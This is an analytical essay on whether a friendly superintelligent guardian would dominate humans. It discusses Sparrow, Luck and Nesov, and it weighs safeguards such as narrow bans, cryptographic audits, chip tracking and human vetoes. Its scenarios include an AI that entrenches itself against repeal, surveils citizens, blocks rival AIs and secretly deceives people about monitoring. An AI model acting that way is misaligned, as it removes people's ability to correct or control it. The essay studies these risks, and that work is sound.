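Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks a superintelligence could override any right of repeal that people had. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) opens with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we are lucky, the computers might keep us as pets. Many researchers hope to avoid disaster by making superintelligence friendly, but Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". His argument has six steps.

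1. People are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis.
2. Power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects.
3. It is not enough for the powerful to listen. People must be able to contest decisions and, if they remain unconvinced, to stop them. The ultimate check on a government is the citizens' capacity to overthrow it.
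4. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
5. However friendly it was, only its own wishes would keep it from harming people.
6. People who lived alongside it would therefore be dominated, and so unfree.

Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence, people should think again about researching AI at all.

He takes the fourth step from other writers and calls it an article of faith among them. The step fits a mature guardian much better than a young one that still needs people. If he is right about everything else, human freedom would shrink as the guardian's need for people faded.

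*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) supports the third step. They argue that people ordinarily control a state through elections and courts, but that a government might ignore both. The knowledge that people would unite to resist should deter it from doing so.

Sparrow considers a possible exception to the fifth step. People might stay free if the machine were designed so that it could never want to act against them. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, or that a mind so limited would be a genuine agent. He also worries that the machine might misunderstand human interests and that nobody could then correct the mistake.

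The doubt about agency is the weakest of these. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit also accepts that an internal restraint can reduce domination, but only if it is disabling in the way a deep-seated neurosis is. A guardian might meet this condition if it were incapable of dissolving the city's parliament, but would fail it if it merely had no wish to. The practical doubts are more serious, because nobody knows how to build such an incapacity into a superintelligence or confirm that it is there.

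### When the check is also the threat

To overthrow a guardian, people would need the means, a plan, and confidence that others would join in. The city's restrictions remove most of these. Without advanced computers, its people have no weapon that could work, and without private communications, they cannot plan in secret. The ban on amendment also prevents them from removing the guardian lawfully. Even a guardian with no dislike of freedom might choose these restrictions, because they are the obvious way to protect itself.

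Some invented numbers show how large the conflict could be. Suppose that a check is real only if an uprising would have at least a one-in-ten chance of success, and that over the guardian's whole future there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people attempt one. If success would cost the guardian everything, its expected loss is

10⁻¹ × 10⁻³ × 1 = 10⁻⁴

This is 10,000 times the security cost of leaving people unpoliced in the earlier example, and far more than a guardian could accept if it would give up only a billionth of its future for humanity. A guardian that valued human self-rule at a thousandth of its future could accept it, and might even welcome the check as protection against its own mistakes.

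Simpson finds a similar conflict in purely human politics. He argues that if the people are strong enough to control their government, they are also strong enough to gang up on any individual, so somebody always dominates. Lovett and Pettit answer that a group may be able to act together for one purpose but not for another. People can act together only if they know that the others want the same thing and they share an obvious plan. Citizens may meet both conditions for defending their constitution but neither for persecuting a neighbour. Pettit compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no common plan for attacking cyclists.

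Ideally, a check on the guardian would be just as specific, strong enough to protect the city but useless for anything else. A strike by power workers comes fairly close while the guardian is young, but a superintelligence belonging to the city would not. Pettit distinguishes groups that can only carry out a few ready-made plans from those that can devise new ones as circumstances change. Any AI able to hold off a mature guardian at the city limits would have to be very good at devising new plans, and it could use that skill to compete for other planets. The city's strongest possible protection is therefore a rival AI, which is what the guardian most wants to prevent.

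### Luck's comparison with God

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, thinks being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. He replaces the AI in Sparrow's argument with an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. God could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could overthrow him. Sparrow's reasons for calling a friendly AI our master apply equally to God, so anyone who would like God to exist, believer or not, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

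Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He thinks they should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy or subdue every alien civilisation. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while an AI that could act against them might step in. He thinks the future with the second AI is plainly better, even though that AI dominates people. He finds some support in family life, where parents dominate their children and could not care for them properly otherwise.

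The comparison with God offers limited reassurance, because God is perfectly good by definition, while people would have to find out whether a guardian was good. Luck admits that he is not particularly confident about this. His example of the aliens justifies only preventing an atrocity. That might cover closing a laboratory that was about to release a lethal AI, but not one whose work made the guardian's own future a billionth less secure. Parents lose most of their power when their children grow up, but the city's ban on amendment lasts forever.

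Even if Luck is right, he has shown only that domination can be worth accepting. The people of the city might be better off under such a guardian, but they would not be governing themselves.

### Nesov on human decisions

Nesov develops his comparison of a superintelligence to the laws of physics in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*. He argues that your decisions would still be yours if a superintelligence merely predicted them or carried them out for you, but that if it rewrote your brain, the decisions that followed would not be.

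Subtler influences are harder to judge, so he proposes considering all the lives a person might lead, including some in worlds without superintelligent AIs or highly skilled swindlers, but excluding any in which something rewrites the person's mind. The person's choices across the remaining lives show which decisions are legitimately theirs, and their own judgements within those lives should mostly settle how to interpret those choices. A superintelligence could not make this process unnecessary, because an answer reached without consulting how people would decide is not their decision.

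If the standard works, the city's laws could belong to its citizens even if the guardian drafted and enforced every one of them. The standard would also help a well-meaning guardian tell real consent from consent that its own persuasion had produced, a distinction that Stilz's theory depends on.

But a guardian, unlike the laws of physics, could change its mind. Theorists of domination generally agree that bad weather dominates nobody, but a guardian would decide whether to consult those imagined lives and whether to act on the result. Suppose that most citizens, on reflection, would repeal the ban on advanced computers. A guardian that followed their legitimate decisions would have to allow the repeal, and one that kept the ban would be overruling them. Nesov accepts that a superintelligence might ignore people. He makes a good case that human decisions could still matter in a world run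 by one, but he doesn't identify anything that would force it to respect them.

A commenter on his post raises a more practical worry, that people would defer to the AI and let their own skills decay. Nesov replies that his post was answering a different claim, that humans naturally become unnecessary. The worry still applies to the city. A parliament that had asked the guardian to draft its laws for a century might no longer have anyone who could draft them.

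### The ban on private armies

Democracies already forbid people to raise private armies or build nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone feels enslaved as a result. A ban on rival AIs might seem no different.

Such bans can even make people freer. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, the philosopher Callum Zavos MacRae discusses Andreas Schmidt's imaginary Wild West, where everyone is armed, whoever shoots first almost certainly kills, and no law punishes the killer. Everyone has equal power but is at everyone else's mercy. The world might look like this if every city had its own superintelligence, and the guardian's ban would protect cities from one another as well as protecting the guardian.

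But a state that disarms its citizens keeps its own weapons. Republicans accept this because citizens can vote the government out, challenge it in court and, as a last resort, resist it. The city has no such control over its guardian. The comparison with private armies is therefore a good defence of the ban, but not of the guardian's position. Citizens of a democracy can also campaign for different weapons laws and pass them.

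Many people today have little control over their governments either. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a despot would fall if his subjects merely stopped obeying. Pettit replies that they may be unable to stop, because they have no shared plan that each can expect the others to follow. Subjects of a despot already lack the check that Sparrow considers essential. Some might reasonably prefer a mild guardian to the ruler they have, though citizens of a working democracy would have more to lose.

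### Dissent and experiment under observation

Surveillance could weaken opposition even if the guardian never punished anyone. Lovett and Pettit give the example of a woman who jogs through a park near her home. Any two of her neighbors could attack her together, but she has little to fear from most of them, because anyone who wanted to attack her would have to sound out strangers to find an accomplice, and risk exposing himself to people who disapproved. In a city where the guardian hears everything, a citizen who wanted to end its rule would face the same risk, so even if thousands of others agreed, none of them would dare to be the first to raise the idea.

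Lovett and Pettit say that intimidation can stop citizens from becoming a group capable of resistance. Even a guardian that tolerated every protest would intimidate anyone who doubted that its tolerance would last. Sparrow expects people to try to please a superintelligence in case it turned against them, much as dogs and cats try to please their owners. He adds that planning is harder when you worry about how your superiors will respond.

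Research would probably suffer in a similar way. Scientists would not always know whether the rule against advanced computers covered their work. Careful ones would avoid anything close to the limit, so the city would lose some harmless research along with the dangerous kind. It might also avoid unusual schools, new forms of government or experiments in enhancing the human mind, because nobody could predict what would alarm the guardian.

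However, a guardian that kept its observations to itself and stopped officials from spying could make it safer to criticise the mayor than it is in many countries now. Most dissidents today fear their own government, employer or neighbours much more than any machine.

The guardian could also watch in secret, which would frighten no one and let people speak and experiment as freely as before. But if it told them that they were alone, Pettit would count the deception as interference, and they would remain dominated without knowing it.

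Open surveillance could influence people long after the guardian last used its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who has never been threatened but has seen the boss fire others, and so does whatever the boss asks. If the guardian closed a single laboratory in its first decade, people might still avoid that kind of research generations later. Philosophers have paid little attention to how long this effect lasts.

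## Arrangements that might reduce the risk and keep more self-rule

The hypothetical city lost much of its self-rule because its guardian watched everything and kept bans that voters could not lift. A guardian could protect itself in ways that leave people more power. It could make itself harder to hurt, ban less, learn less from its inspections or let humans share in the decisions. Its designers could also limit its power before giving it any. A guardian could combine these arrangements, but each leaves it with some risk.

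### Hardening the guardian

The least intrusive option is for the guardian to leave people alone and strengthen its own defences. It could keep copies of itself in many places, move its industry off Earth, replace human-written software and stockpile whatever it cannot quickly rebuild. Strikes, seizures and blockades would then do it little harm. Humans would keep all their powers, including the power to build a superintelligence.

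That last power is the difficulty. Soares objected in *But why would the AI kill us?* that such robustness would be harder to achieve than taking humanity apart. A guardian that wants people alive would compare hardening with policing, but hardening still seems to take a lot of resources, because it has to cover everything the guardian owns, while police have to cover the places where people live. If hardening took a millionth of the guardian's resources, an illustrative figure, that would be a hundred times what the guardian would expect to lose in the worked example by leaving people unpoliced and taking no other precautions.

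The comparison changes if the guardian needs the defences anyway. It might expect to meet hostile aliens, or worry that some of its distant copies will drift from its goals. Protection against human-built rivals would then require few additional defences. The participant who proposed superintelligent police for every human seems to assume something like this, since he describes the AI society's ordinary machines as impregnable.

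Some dangers would remain even for a well-defended guardian. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing space, considers a future in which defence is so much easier than attack that star systems are safe from conquest. A rogue system could still race to grab unclaimed resources, wasting energy that others might have used. If physics allows it, a rogue system might also trigger false vacuum decay, which no defence could stop and which would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. A hardened guardian might also survive a rival AI that killed everyone on Earth, so a guardian that cared about people would have to protect them as well as itself.

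### Banning only superintelligence

A guardian could instead forbid people to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) and leave everything else to them. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes something close to this. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The AI would keep the peace between countries and leave even individual murders to the ordinary police. It would block comparably powerful AIs, or audit them to make sure they would not do anything it would want to prevent.

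Unlike Goertzel's Nanny, the proposed guardian would keep improving itself, so it could safely allow people to have increasingly powerful AIs. People could eventually own systems far more capable than the guardian was when it took power, as long as those systems stayed well behind the guardian's current capabilities.

Keeping the watchman's remit narrow is difficult. Even in the original proposal, it also prevents bioterrorism, premature claims to space, permanent dictatorship and extortion in negotiations. One commenter objected that governments would never accept these extra duties. Another asked what the watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. A ban on superintelligence alone would avoid most of these disputes, though someone would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent.

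Enforcement also tends to spread, as it did in MIRI's draft treaty, and newer work shows where a narrow ban starts to break down. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. As dangerous AI comes to need less compute, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first:

- A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot.
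- At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.
- At 100, the whole site fits inside a 12-metre container.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips may have no traceable owner.

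Research needs even less hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. An enforcer that watched only large data centres would miss much of the research that makes small ones dangerous.

A guardian could put off this problem by controlling the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the guardian has to search for hidden ones only once. After one thorough search, it could leave homes and universities mostly alone. This might work for a long time, but it would stop working once small secret factories could make good enough chips or ordinary home computers were enough for a rival. The guardian would then have to accept more risk or widen the ban.

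### Checks that reveal only a violation

A guardian that has to look in more places could still learn less each time. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *structured transparency* for systems that enforce rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

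They divide the problem into five parts. For a guardian checking a human laboratory, these would be:

- *Input privacy*: the checking system can process the laboratory's files without the guardian seeing them.
- *Output privacy*: the guardian cannot work out the contents of the files from the result.
- *Input verification*: the guardian can tell that the files are genuine.
- *Output verification*: both sides can confirm that the system ran the agreed test.
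- *Flow governance*: neither side can change the arrangement alone.

Researchers have begun to build such checks for AI. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first commits to a model's weights, so it cannot swap them later. The auditor then chooses the test texts. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produced the score, while keeping the weights and training data secret. For the main operations, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

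This certifies only how the finished model performs. Proving how the developer trained it is much harder, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because training is long, often involves randomness and needs far more computation. Liang and colleagues mention an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers the easier case of adjusting part of an existing model. Its proof shows whether the training followed the agreed policy, and reveals budgets and short codes that identify the files, but not the training examples.

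A rival AI might pass a performance test by behaving well on the texts chosen for the test and badly elsewhere, so the guardian would want to know what the rival's developers had trained it to do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that hardware records might show whether developers trained a model to follow a particular written constitution, but how to check this privately is an open problem.

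Other methods check what a whole data centre is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that record a hash of everything entering or leaving by cable. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. The auditor receives only the hashes, but can later pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. If the operator misreports 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching it. By the same formula, about 20,700 checks would cut the chance of missing it to one in a billion. The design does not detect hidden data centres.

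Power meters are less intrusive but provide weaker evidence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that an operator could hide extra computation equal to at least 41 per cent of declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the auditor rerun the declared work, this fell to about 6 per cent.

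In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that people will be able to get around most technical checks until much more research is done. A superintelligence could presumably do that research. It could then use checks that confirm a laboratory is not building a rival but don't reveal which staff oppose its rule, which would remove much of the political danger of inspections. Laboratories could also keep their other research secret. The superintelligence would still bear the risk of dangerous work at undeclared sites and of dangerous models that passed the checks.

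People would still have to trust the guardian to look only at what it had agreed to. Liang and colleagues assume that both sides have limited computing power and that the auditor follows the procedure, even if it is curious. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could break the cryptography, and it might not need to if it could hide a camera in the room. Under *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, one commenter suggested using AI inspectors and wiping their memories after each search, so that only the official report survived. Another replied that a promise to search for only one thing should be distrusted by default, and that even an honest search sets a precedent others would be tempted to follow.

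### Human inspectors and a shared veto

People might trust the searches more if humans carried them out. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce limits on AI research, and several would suit human inspectors. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Inspectors could work full-time inside high-risk organisations, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Whistleblowers could receive rewards and protection. The guardian would hear only about confirmed violations, and people would keep control of their police and courts.

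This would leave the guardian with more risk, because human inspectors would miss more and might sympathise with the people they inspected. Suppose they missed one serious project in ten, while the guardian's own police would have missed one in a thousand. The chance of harm would be a hundred times higher. If the chance had been one in a billion with the guardian's police, the expected loss would rise from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹ of the guardian's future, about twice the sunlight figure. A slightly caring guardian might just accept that, especially if it could run a few random checks of its own.

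Humans could also share a veto over new restrictions. *Security without Dystopia*, an essay on structured transparency, describes multi-key permissions, which use cryptography to block a sensitive action until several parties approve it. It also suggests a "query budget", which limits how many questions investigators can ask and gives them wider access only if they find substantial evidence of a serious threat. A guardian might be allowed a fixed number of questions a year about human laboratories and need a key from a human court to ask more.

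Similar proposals would require keys from several parties to start a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists, and that nobody has settled who should hold the keys or what should happen if a key holder doesn't respond. Both questions would be serious under a guardian. A few conspirators could hold up the response to a real emergency if silence blocked a restriction, but if silence counted as consent, the guardian could impose anything while the key holders were unable to reply. MIRI's rule that emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless approved is a reasonable compromise.

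A human veto works only on actions that can't be carried out without human approval. A data centre, for example, can be built so that it won't start without three keys held by different people. But a dominant guardian could close a laboratory without asking, or persuade the key holders to agree to almost anything. The veto would be strongest early on, while the guardian still needed human cooperation.

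### Limits built into the guardian

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann quote James Madison, one of the main drafters of the American constitution, on the difficulty of designing a government. The design must enable the government to control the governed, and then "oblige it to control itself". A guardian's designers could try to meet the second requirement before the guardian gained power.

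One method is to give the guardian's powers an expiry date. Forethought suggests placing a superintelligent watchman on every probe that leaves the solar system. The watchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies out of one another's reach, since a disaster in one could then no longer spread to the rest. But that would take more than a few million years. Expiry dates on individual restrictions would give people more self-rule much sooner. If a ban on some branch of research lapsed every ten years, the guardian would have to justify it again, and people would not be stuck with a rule that was no longer needed.

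Designers could also require the guardian to justify each restriction by publishing its evidence and showing that nothing milder would work. It should also have to justify the combined effect of all the restrictions. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests having one system choose an action, another check that the action falls within the guardian's remit, and a third carry it out.

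The most direct method is to make the guardian value human self-rule for its own sake. Hardening, narrow bans, private checks and human inspectors instead try to reduce the security cost of self-rule. Suppose that leaving a power in human hands has a security cost of 10⁻⁸ of the guardian's future, and the guardian values human control of that power at only 10⁻⁹. It will then take the power away. It would leave the power with humans if better inspections cut the security cost to 10⁻¹⁰, or if it were designed to value human control of the power at 10⁻⁵.

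The two solutions would lead to different outcomes if the danger grew. If a new invention made it a hundred times greater, the security cost under better inspections would rise to 10⁻⁸, and the first guardian would take the power away after all. For the guardian designed to care more, the cost would rise from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, still a tenth of what it is willing to accept, so it would let people keep the power. But it would also accept far more risk, some of which would fall on the people it protects.

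Expiry dates and duties to justify influence a guardian only if it cares about following the procedure, or if someone can make it do so.

### Who could enforce the limits

A commenter on the night-watchman proposal asks, "But who night-watches the night-watchman?" Humans and their courts could not force a mature guardian to do anything.

Another AI might restrain the watchman. In one version of the proposal, there is an American watchman and a Chinese one. The Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American system would oversee the rest of the world. If they were evenly matched, each might stop the other from exceeding its remit. But neither would then be dominant, and the proposal doesn't specify what they should do when they disagree. They might fight, or agree to drop their limits together. Madison's checks and balances also rely on the fact that a person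 can do little without persuading other people, whereas an AI that can copy itself has less need to persuade anyone.

Using several designs of watchman would avoid a bug shared by all of them, but Forethought points out that it would also make it more likely that at least one was flawed. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw, relying on one design carries a 1 per cent chance that protection fails everywhere. With ten independent designs, failure everywhere is almost impossible, but the chance of failure somewhere is nearly 10 per cent, which is worse if a single rogue star system can destroy the others.

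Enforcement is therefore most promising before the guardian becomes dominant. Under the night-watchman proposal, the major powers would agree on the guardian's duties, then check that its developers had trained it to follow them and had not added a back door. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own scheme without such guarantees, because surveillance built to stop catastrophes could also be used to find political dissidents.

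A guardian might also bind itself. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes ways AIs could make verifiable commitments to one another, such as publishing auditable rules or handing decisions to a successor built to honour the deal. But humans would find it much harder to verify the inner workings of a superintelligence, and a mature guardian would have little to gain by binding itself for their benefit.

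Once the guardian is dominant, the limits last only as long as it wants to keep them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AIs are competent enough to prevent their values from drifting, even a slight concern for humanity could persist indefinitely. A guardian that valued self-rule would have the same reason to pass that value on to its successors. But any mistake in the original design would last just as long unless people could correct it. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the watchmen's rules, perhaps through a vote, though it acknowledges that rogue actors could exploit rules that are too easy to change. An arrangement that protects people only through the guardian's wishes would still fail the republican standard of non-domination.

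| Arrangement | Threat it reduces | Powers humans keep | Risk the guardian bears | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Strikes, seizures and disruption; some attacks by a rival AI | All of them | A rival AI that competes for unclaimed resources | Defending everything may take too many resources, and people stay exposed |
| Ban on superintelligence only | A rival AI | Nearly all, except some AI research and the strongest means of defence | Hidden projects and new methods | Enforcement spreads as dangerous AI needs less hardware |
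| Checks that reveal only violations | A rival AI at a declared site | Those left by the ban, with more privacy for research and opposition | Undeclared sites, and models that pass the tests but are dangerous | The guardian can look further than it agreed to |
| Human inspectors and a shared veto | A rival AI, more slowly and less reliably | Policing, courts and a say over new restrictions | Missed projects, delay and disloyal inspectors | The guardian can ignore the veto or persuade those who hold it |
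| Built-in limits | None directly; they restrain the guardian's response | Whatever the guardian values enough to leave alone | Any danger it tolerates for the sake of self-rule | Nobody can enforce them once it is dominant, and design mistakes may last |
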